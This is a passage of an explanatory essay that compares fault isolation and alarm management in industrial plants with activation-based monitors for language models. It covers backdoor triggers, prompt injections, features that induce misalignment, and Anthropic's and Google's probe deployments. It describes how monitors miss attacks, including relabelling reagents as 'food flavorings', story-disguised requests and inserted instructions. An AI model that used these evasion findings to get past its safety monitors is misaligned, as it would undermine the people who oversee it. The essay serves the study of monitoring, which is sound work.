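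The correction can follow any pattern across the variables, not just a single sensor. One such pattern is a fault signature, the pattern a known fault produced in the past. Yoon and MacGregor (2001), in *Fault diagnosis with multivariate statistical models part I*, add data on past faults because a model fitted only to normal operation contains no information about causes. An engineer can then look for the stored signature that, when subtracted, brings the readings closest to normal. However, a new fault has no stored signature, and two faults can leave the same errors. In the second row of the table, subtracting either a signature for "thermometers 1 and 2 both high" or one for "thermometer 3 low" brings Q to zero.

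### When several sensors fail

In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013) simulated six sensors, two of which failed together. Ordinary contributions to Q identified the right pair in at most 7% of cases, whatever the size of the fault. Picking the sensors whose own readings lay furthest from normal worked better overall than any of the three kinds of contribution they tested, which included reconstruction and the products of errors and readings. Reconstruction was better for small faults in a single sensor. The researchers advise engineers to use all the variables together for detection and then look at each variable separately for isolation, unless the components have a clear physical meaning. In the thermometer example, the separate readings of 3, 3 and 0 show which two thermometers are faulty.

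Another approach is to look for a small set of changed variables that would explain the whole alarm. *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (Ebrahimi, Ranjan and Paynabar, 2018) does this with a regression that penalises each additional variable, assuming that most faults affect only a few. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) reports that such methods reduce smearing but do not eliminate it. In its simulation with 15 variables, reconstruction found the one faulty sensor but also gave high values to four healthy ones. *ABIGX* (2023) adds that considering one variable at a time could be a serious problem for nonlinear models, and searches for combinations of variables instead.

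Using repeated readings also helps identify the faulty sensor. In *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022) injected faults into flight data from a light aircraft with 18 sensors, sampled ten times a second. At each sample, the sensor with the largest contribution gains 0.01 points and every other sensor loses 0.005. The system identifies a sensor as faulty when its score reaches 0.2, which takes at least two seconds. A sensor's score rises in the long run only if it has the largest contribution in more than a third of the samples, so the effect of brief misidentifications fades, but smearing that always favours the same healthy sensor would still get that sensor identified as faulty.

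Even when isolation picks out the right variable, it doesn't identify the cause of the fault. A reactor's temperature reading may be wrong because of the thermometer, the cooling valve or the feed, and PCA models only the correlations among measured variables. Yoon and MacGregor (2000) compared the PCA approach with causal models of a simulated chemical reactor and concluded that their strengths are complementary. Engineers can at least follow a pipe or a wiring diagram from the suspect variable to its possible causes.

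### What takes the place of a sensor

The simplest remedy for smearing, reading the variables directly, does not work for activations because a single coordinate usually has no meaning that anyone could state. Models seem to store a property, such as the language of a text, as a direction spread over many coordinates, and to store more properties than they have coordinates. A reviewer would therefore learn almost nothing from a contribution plot of 8,192 coordinates. Principal components don't solve this, since even in industrial plants they do not always have a physical interpretation, as Bersimis and colleagues note.

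Researchers have also tried tracing alarms to layers, probe directions and sparse-autoencoder features. The operator can use the layer to see how far into the model's computation the activations became unusual. Researchers name a probe direction when they choose the labelled examples to train it, but they name a sparse-autoencoder feature after training, from the texts that activate it.

### Layers

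Min and colleagues' detector suits the first approach because it computes a separate score for each layer before combining them. They looked at which layers' scores rose most in models with 28 to 48 layers, numbered from 0.

| Prompts | Where the anomaly was largest |
|---|---|
| "Do anything now" templates and gibberish suffixes | Layers 0–5 |
| Milder role-play | Layers 3–12 |
| Harmful request alone | Layers 12–23 |
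| Instruction inserted in an email or a programming question | Usually the middle third |
| Backdoor trigger | Last third in 34 of 56 models, middle third in 19, first third in 3 |

Min and colleagues describe this pattern as preliminary. They suggest that odd wording disturbs the early layers, that an inserted instruction competes with the user's task in the middle ones, and that a backdoor acts where the model commits to its output. The pattern is too inconsistent to identify the kind of threat from a single alarm. In four of the eight combinations of model and setting, a harmless inserted instruction had its largest effect in the last third of the layers, as backdoors usually did. On Llama, half the backdoors were easiest to detect in the middle third. Min and colleagues also measured "largest" differently for each kind of threat, which makes the depths harder to compare.

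None of this establishes that the anomalous layer caused the behaviour. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so a disturbance at layer 3 changes the input to every later layer. This smearing runs in one direction, and a late peak may be the result of a much earlier disturbance. One check would be to insert a layer's activation from a clean version of the prompt into the run on the suspicious version and see whether the answer returns to normal. Researchers call this activation patching, and it resembles correcting one sensor at a time. Min and colleagues measured the layers without altering them, so their evidence is correlational. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreak prompts change the model's attention in consistent, localised places, but this evidence is also correlational because it came from comparing averages over jailbreak and benign prompts.

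### Probe directions

An alarm from a probe trained on harmful requests may not mean that the model has recognised harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested this for two such probes on the same model, one reading layer 8 and the other layer 16.

| What the probe had to separate | AUROC, layer 8 | AUROC, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and benign prompts from one benchmark | 0.643 | 0.933 |
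| Two collections of harmless prompts | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The layer-8 probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at detecting harm, so its alarms mostly indicate a topic. The layer-16 probe detected harm in ordinary prompts, although it also responded to topic. It missed all 300 harmful prompts that an attacker had adapted to get past defences. Every one scored below the threshold, and their average score was 66 points lower than that of plain harmful prompts. A probe's name is therefore a hypothesis about what it measures. These tests show only whether its score correlates with harm. To find out whether the model uses the probe's direction, someone would have to change the activation along it and see whether the answer changes.

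*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* describes a test that finds the directions in which a batch of prompts differs from benign traffic, without needing them specified in advance. On a set of Llama 3 jailbreaks, it found two groups, one of prompts that wrap the request in an elaborate scaffold and one of direct requests. The two groups' directions were nearly at right angles, so a monitor that relies on a single "jailbreak direction" can miss most of the shift from one group. For example, if both groups shift the activations equally far and 90% of the training examples are scaffolded, the average direction captures only about 11% of the shift that a direct request produces.

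However, the same two groups also appeared in benign data, so the directions may describe how people write prompts, whether or not they are attacking. As with the layers, the test shows that the batches differ, but only an intervention could show that the difference makes a model comply.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild an activation h from a short list of ingredients:

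h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature for the current token. b is a constant. The autoencoder has many more features than the activation has coordinates, but only a few can be active at a time. One that Vetter and colleagues used for Llama has about 131,000 features for 4,096 coordinates, and at most 64 are active on any token. Because each feature is rarely active, the texts that activate it often have something in common. A person or another language model reads those texts and writes a description of the feature, such as "requests to bypass restrictions".

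The autoencoder's features are the closest thing a model has to a list of named sensors, but the names are guesses and the list is incomplete. The part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild belongs to no feature, so looking only at features would miss a fault there, just as using a T² chart without a Q chart would. There are also far more features than coordinates, so their directions overlap and the same shift can be divided among them in more than one way.

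Vetter and colleagues compared misaligned models with models fine-tuned on good answers by measuring how much each feature's average strength changed. The result is in effect a contribution plot with at least 131,000 bars, one per feature. Features related to alignment stood out most clearly in the middle layers. Most of the large shifts in early layers concerned the structure of the prompt, and most of those in later layers concerned the structure of the output. This fits the finding that a layer-8 probe responded mainly to topic.

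Here, at least, the researchers went beyond correlation. From the features that had shifted most in the four models, they picked 126 by their descriptions and added each one to the activations of a well-behaved model:

h′ = h + αd

They increased α as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or fewer. About a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment, while randomly drawn ones almost never did, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the result. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an uncensored or evil persona. Adding it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the worst of the harmful fine-tunes.

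Adding a feature can show that it is able to cause misalignment, but not that it did so in a particular model. The better test is to subtract the feature from the misaligned model, as an engineer would correct a suspect sensor. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature, linked to megalomaniacal declarations, lowered the misalignment rate from 17–28% to about 1%, whether the harmful training data concerned medicine, law or security. But subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment when added to Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently repair the misaligned models. Several features may be able to cause the same behaviour, and the strongest may not be the one that caused it in a particular model.

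A successful repair can also suggest the wrong cause. After bad medical training, adding a feature for the model's role as an assistant cut Llama's misalignment rate from 23% to under 2%. Fine-tuning had weakened that feature, which may have been part of the cause. But a strong push towards the assistant role might suppress bad behaviour whatever its cause, much as opening a cooling valve lowers a reactor's temperature whatever heated it.

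### Three questions after an alarm

An operator who receives an alarm wants to know which internal component changed, which input or update caused the change, and whether the resulting behaviour is harmful. Different methods can answer these questions, but no single method answers all three.

| Method | Which component moved? | Which input or update moved it? | Is the behaviour harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
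| Scores for each layer | Roughly | No | No |
| Probes | Only along directions that have a probe | No | Only if the labels suit the new traffic |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Yes, with approximate names | No | A hint, from the names |
| Rerunning the prompt with parts removed | No | Yes, for inputs | No |
| Running stored prompts on the old and new models | No | Yes, for whole updates | No |
| Grading the model's answers | No | No | Yes, as far as the grader is reliable |

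Operators are best placed to answer the second question because they can repeat a model's computation exactly, which no plant can do with a batch of chemicals. In Min and colleagues' matched emails, one email about a payment scored 3.5 on Llama, below the alarm threshold of 5.2. The same email with an inserted instruction to answer in cipher scored 19.0. Since nothing else had changed, the insertion caused the alarm. An operator without a clean copy could delete one passage at a time and see when the score drops. This takes many runs, but only for prompts that have already raised an alarm. As with sensors, this method could fail if two passages are each enough to raise the score.

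Tracing a fault to its training data is much harder. Vetter and colleagues knew that bad answers had shifted the features because they had chosen the data and had a matching model trained on good answers. To try to find where the features originally came from, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated them. The top documents were full of villains, domination and manipulation. Models fine-tuned on lightly cleaned versions of such documents often became incoherent but hardly misaligned. Fine-tuning on instruction-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same material made up to 10% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with about 4% for pairs written from random documents at the same setting. The text that activates a feature most strongly may therefore not be the text that causes the fault, and an operator who removed only the top-ranked documents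 from a training set might leave the cause in place.

The size of the alarm does not indicate whether the model did any harm, which is the third question, so someone still has to read the model's answer. The email with the harmless cipher instruction scored 19.0 on Llama, but the same email with code to open a network tunnel scored only 8.4. A programming question scored 4.2 when clean and 3.7 with an inserted command that would give an outsider control of the computer.

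## Operating records from industrial plants and deployed models

Plants have decades of records of what happens when people have to respond to alarms, often far too many of them. The public record for language models is much shorter. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described activation probes built for their own services.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the accident. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several other failures. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The displays gave no overview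 of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

Detection had therefore worked, since nobody in the control room could have thought the plant was normal. But the operators needed to know what was wrong, and hundreds of separate alarms are a poor way to find out. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes HSE's 1997 recommendations that safety-critical alarms should stand out from the rest, that there should be no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor, and that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

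### Alarm rates before and during an upset

HSE also commissioned a survey of alarm systems, and *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) reported significant shortcomings at a number of the plants visited. *Synopsis* (Campbell Brown, 1997), a BP engineer's notes from the conference where Bransby and Jenkinson presented the work, gives more detail. The survey covered 14 operating sites, including four refineries and three power stations. At some sites, alarms averaged more than one every two minutes. Many were repeats or came from equipment that was out of service, and operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly". This is useful field evidence for Axelsson's assumption that people stop paying attention when most alarms are false, but it doesn't include a figure for how often this happened.

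The survey also makes the Milford Haven explosion harder to interpret. If overload was common at plants that had not exploded, it can't cause an explosion on its own, and an investigation of one accident can't show how much overload raised the risk.

The survey led to Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a guide that HSE endorses. The guide's fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). Human Factors 101 gives the guide's benchmarks as one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of an upset. Actual rates have often been much higher. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, puts the industry average at two to four alarms every ten minutes. HPOG, a human-factors group in the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant with one alarm a minute. The table converts these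 and some of the rates in Campbell Brown's notes to a common unit.

| Plant or benchmark | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA benchmark, steady operation | 1 |
| Industry average | 2–4 |
| Typical nuclear plant early in its life | 3.5 |
| Sizewell B nuclear plant, 1997, "alert" alarms only | 5 |
| Petrochemical plant described by HPOG | 10 |
| Typical nuclear plant during an alarm flood | 6,000 |

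These rates are only roughly comparable, because some control rooms divide their alarms among several operators. But operators could not read 6,000 alarms in ten minutes, however they divided them. Human Factors 101 reports 8,500 alarms in one shift at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998.

A few faulty or badly set alarms can account for most of a plant's alarm activity, so engineers can remove most of it by fixing those few. Sizewell B had about 11,000 possible alarms, and 70 of them produced half of the alert alarms in March 1997. At HPOG's petrochemical plant, nine alarms made up 85% of the activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week.

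### How plants reduced the load

Under the American standard ISA-18.2, an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five per ten minutes, according to the IChemE Safety Centre. With a single limit of ten, a rate that hovered around ten would count as many short floods.

A deadband applies the same idea to one sensor. Suppose a temperature alarm sounds at 150 °C and clears at 148 °C. A reading that wavers between 149 and 151 °C sets it off once, but might set off an alarm with no deadband dozens of times. A deadband keeps the alarm active for longer after the temperature starts to fall but, unlike a delay timer, does not postpone the first alarm. Engineers at Sizewell tested for unstable alarms by running the alarm log through a 30-second filter and counting how many events disappeared.

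When an alarm repeats anyway, operators can shelve it, which silences it for a while. Drax power station did this automatically. An alarm that sounded about ten times in five minutes was shelved for 20 minutes, and if it did so again within 20 minutes of returning, it was shelved for twice as long. The period could keep doubling up to 640 minutes, almost 11 hours. A real fault might begin in the same equipment during that time, and the only reminder on the operator's list would be the shelved alarm's different colour. The engineers chose all these numbers from experience.

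More ambitious remedies change what counts as an alarm. HSE's principle is that every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a defined response, with enough time to carry it out. An event that has no response belongs in a log. Sizewell B separated alerts from "information" alarms, and its software downgraded some alerts depending on the state of the plant. It also grouped related alarms and let operators shelve them. The plant estimated that without these measures it would have averaged about 6,500 alarms a day instead of 730. Giving each cause a single alarm would also reduce the 696 alarms from four duplicate sets of protection equipment to 233. But the operators were used to a high rate and resisted further reductions.

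Results depended a good deal on who reported them. A software vendor told the conference that switching alarms on and off with the plant's state had reduced the alarms during one heater shutdown from 176 to 14, or by 92%. When BP tried the same product at its Grangemouth refinery, alarms fell by 18% in one shutdown and 23.5% in another. The vendor's figures may be accurate, but it may have reported its best example.

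All these remedies carry a risk, because raising a limit or disabling an alarm may hide a fault. One of the failures at Milford Haven was a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. Operators should assess the consequences of changing an alarm limit or a model monitor's threshold before they change it.

### Operators who disagree about the same alarm

Before nuisance alarms can be counted, someone has to decide which alarms are nuisances. EEMUA recommends a questionnaire in which operators classify each alarm as requiring action, requiring a check, worth noting, of little use, or a nuisance. Atkinson tested the questionnaire by having 13 qualified operators from one site complete the same exercise in a realistic simulator and rate the same 28 alarms.

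The operators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.175. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and even tentative conclusions usually require at least 0.67. Five operators said one of the alarms required action, three said it required a check, four said it was worth noting, and one said it was a nuisance. A second exercise with six operators gave an alpha of 0.196.

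If trained operators disagree this much about a pump or a valve, people who review flagged conversations may well disagree about whether a question on toxins was harmful. Before publishing a false-alarm rate, a company would need to have several reviewers judge the same cases and to report how often they agree.

Atkinson also questions the common assumption in safety studies that an operator will fail to respond properly to only one alarm in ten. Such studies often use this figure without real evidence.

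### Anthropic's probe on live traffic

Anthropic's system monitors for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and automatically refuses when it raises an alarm. Its probe is supervised, so its record is no evidence about general anomaly detectors or about misbehaviour acquired in training.

The probe scores every token as the model writes. In use, Cunningham and colleagues smooth these scores with an EWMA because it stores only one number between tokens.

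Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to explain how to make a toxin. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / (sum of exp(z̄) over all tokens)

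where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score before its conversion to a probability. A token with a score of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore keep its score low during the harmless opening at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal.

When the probe escalates an exchange to the separate classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic but didn't control the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%. The table compares this system with three earlier designs.

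| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

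The saving in compute is the clearest result. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% Anthropic had published for an earlier system, but in their own comparison the previous generation's rate was only 0.073%, and two designs that use more compute had lower rates than the new one.

The first two systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real users' messages, and both refused less than that in production. In Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments, thresholds set on curated prompts had flagged more than intended. The production results are somewhat reassuring about false alarms, but a system that refuses less than planned may also miss more attacks.

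### Reading a refusal rate of 0.05%

Out of a million exchanges, the system would escalate 55,000 and refuse 500. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the 500 are harmful, though some presumably are. Even if all 500 refusals were mistakes, the false-alarm rate would be only 0.05%, far below the 1% in many of the experiments on activation monitors.

The share of refusals that are correct can vary widely at the same rate. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 70% of the harmful ones, 70 of the 500 refusals are correct, or 14%. If harmful exchanges are ten times rarer, the share is 1.4%. Reviewing the refusals would show the actual share, and the work is manageable. At EEMUA's rate of one alarm every ten minutes, a reviewer would need about ten eight-hour shifts for the 500 refusals. Reviewing the 55,000 escalated exchanges would take more than 1,100 shifts.

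In offline tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of exchanges concern biology or chemistry and all refusals occur in those exchanges, their refusal rate would be 5%, a hundred times the published average of 0.05%.

### What the red teams found

Anthropic also paid people to attack each system by trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted only if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

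Earlier attacks had exploited the use of separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. For example, attackers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looked innocent to a classifier that read only the reply. Some of these attacks also made the model's answers worse, and two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

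Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. No method worked on all eight questions. The vulnerability rate per attempt was about a quarter of the previous generation's, but one discovery is weak evidence. If both systems were equally easy to break and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between some rounds.

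Participants in the paid programme found no method that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier system in the third row. Experts outside the programme later found such methods, with considerable effort and automated tools. A clean red-team record therefore depends on who was attacking and for how long.

### Google's probes and million-token prompts

Google's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues chose this harm partly because such requests are hard to tell apart from the legitimate questions of security professionals and ordinary programmers. Their probes are also supervised and monitor only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

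When they set the thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. This reflects how rare attacks are. It also means that people who work in security are the most likely to be flagged by mistake. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

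The main difficulty was prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that typically contained over 900,000 tokens of code, some with a harmful request inserted. A probe that averages over all the tokens is almost useless on these long prompts, because a 100-token request moves the average only about 1/9,000 as much as it would on its own.

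Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution, but harmless code then has 900,000 chances to produce a high score. The selected probe compromises by computing a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, with weights learned in training, and taking the highest of these averages.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
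|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe (learned weights over all tokens) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

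Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Conversations that turn malicious over several turns remained difficult to detect, even though the training data included some. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them and raised false alarms on 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. The published percentages for those harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so 11.5% probably means seven out of 61. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%.

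Deliberately disguised attacks were even harder to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. They also list wide error bars on several results as a limitation, and they did not test whether a monitor could stop a reply partway through.

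These findings informed the probes that Google then deployed in public versions of Gemini. The error rates, however, come from test sets, some built from real users' prompts, so they are more like the results of a factory's acceptance test than the entries in its alarm log.

### Misses, and records that nobody has to publish

A plant finds out about some of its missed faults, because a fault that raises no alarm may still spoil a batch or start a fire. When a model monitor misses a harmful request, any resulting harm happens elsewhere, and the operator may never learn of it. Reading random conversations that raised no alarm is a slow way to find misses. If 30 in every million are misses, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding misses through red-team exercises takes less effort, but these exercises only measure how the monitor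 performs against the people who took part.

The two kinds of record also become public for different reasons. HSE investigated the Milford Haven refinery because it had exploded, and reports prompted by accidents overrepresent plants where things went badly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose what to measure and publish about their own systems. Both papers include unflattering results, such as the outside experts' jailbreaks and the 42% miss rate, but readers cannot tell what either company left out.

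Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate is a single average for one month and one model, which is the most serious gap for anyone interested in drift. The daily rate might have been steady, or it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.08% as users changed. Publishing the daily counts would distinguish these cases. If there were a million exchanges a day and refusals were independent, a steady rate of 0.05% would give about 500 refusals a day, with three-sigma limits at about 433 and 567. The limits would need to be wider if refusals clustered, for instance because one user kept rewording the same request.
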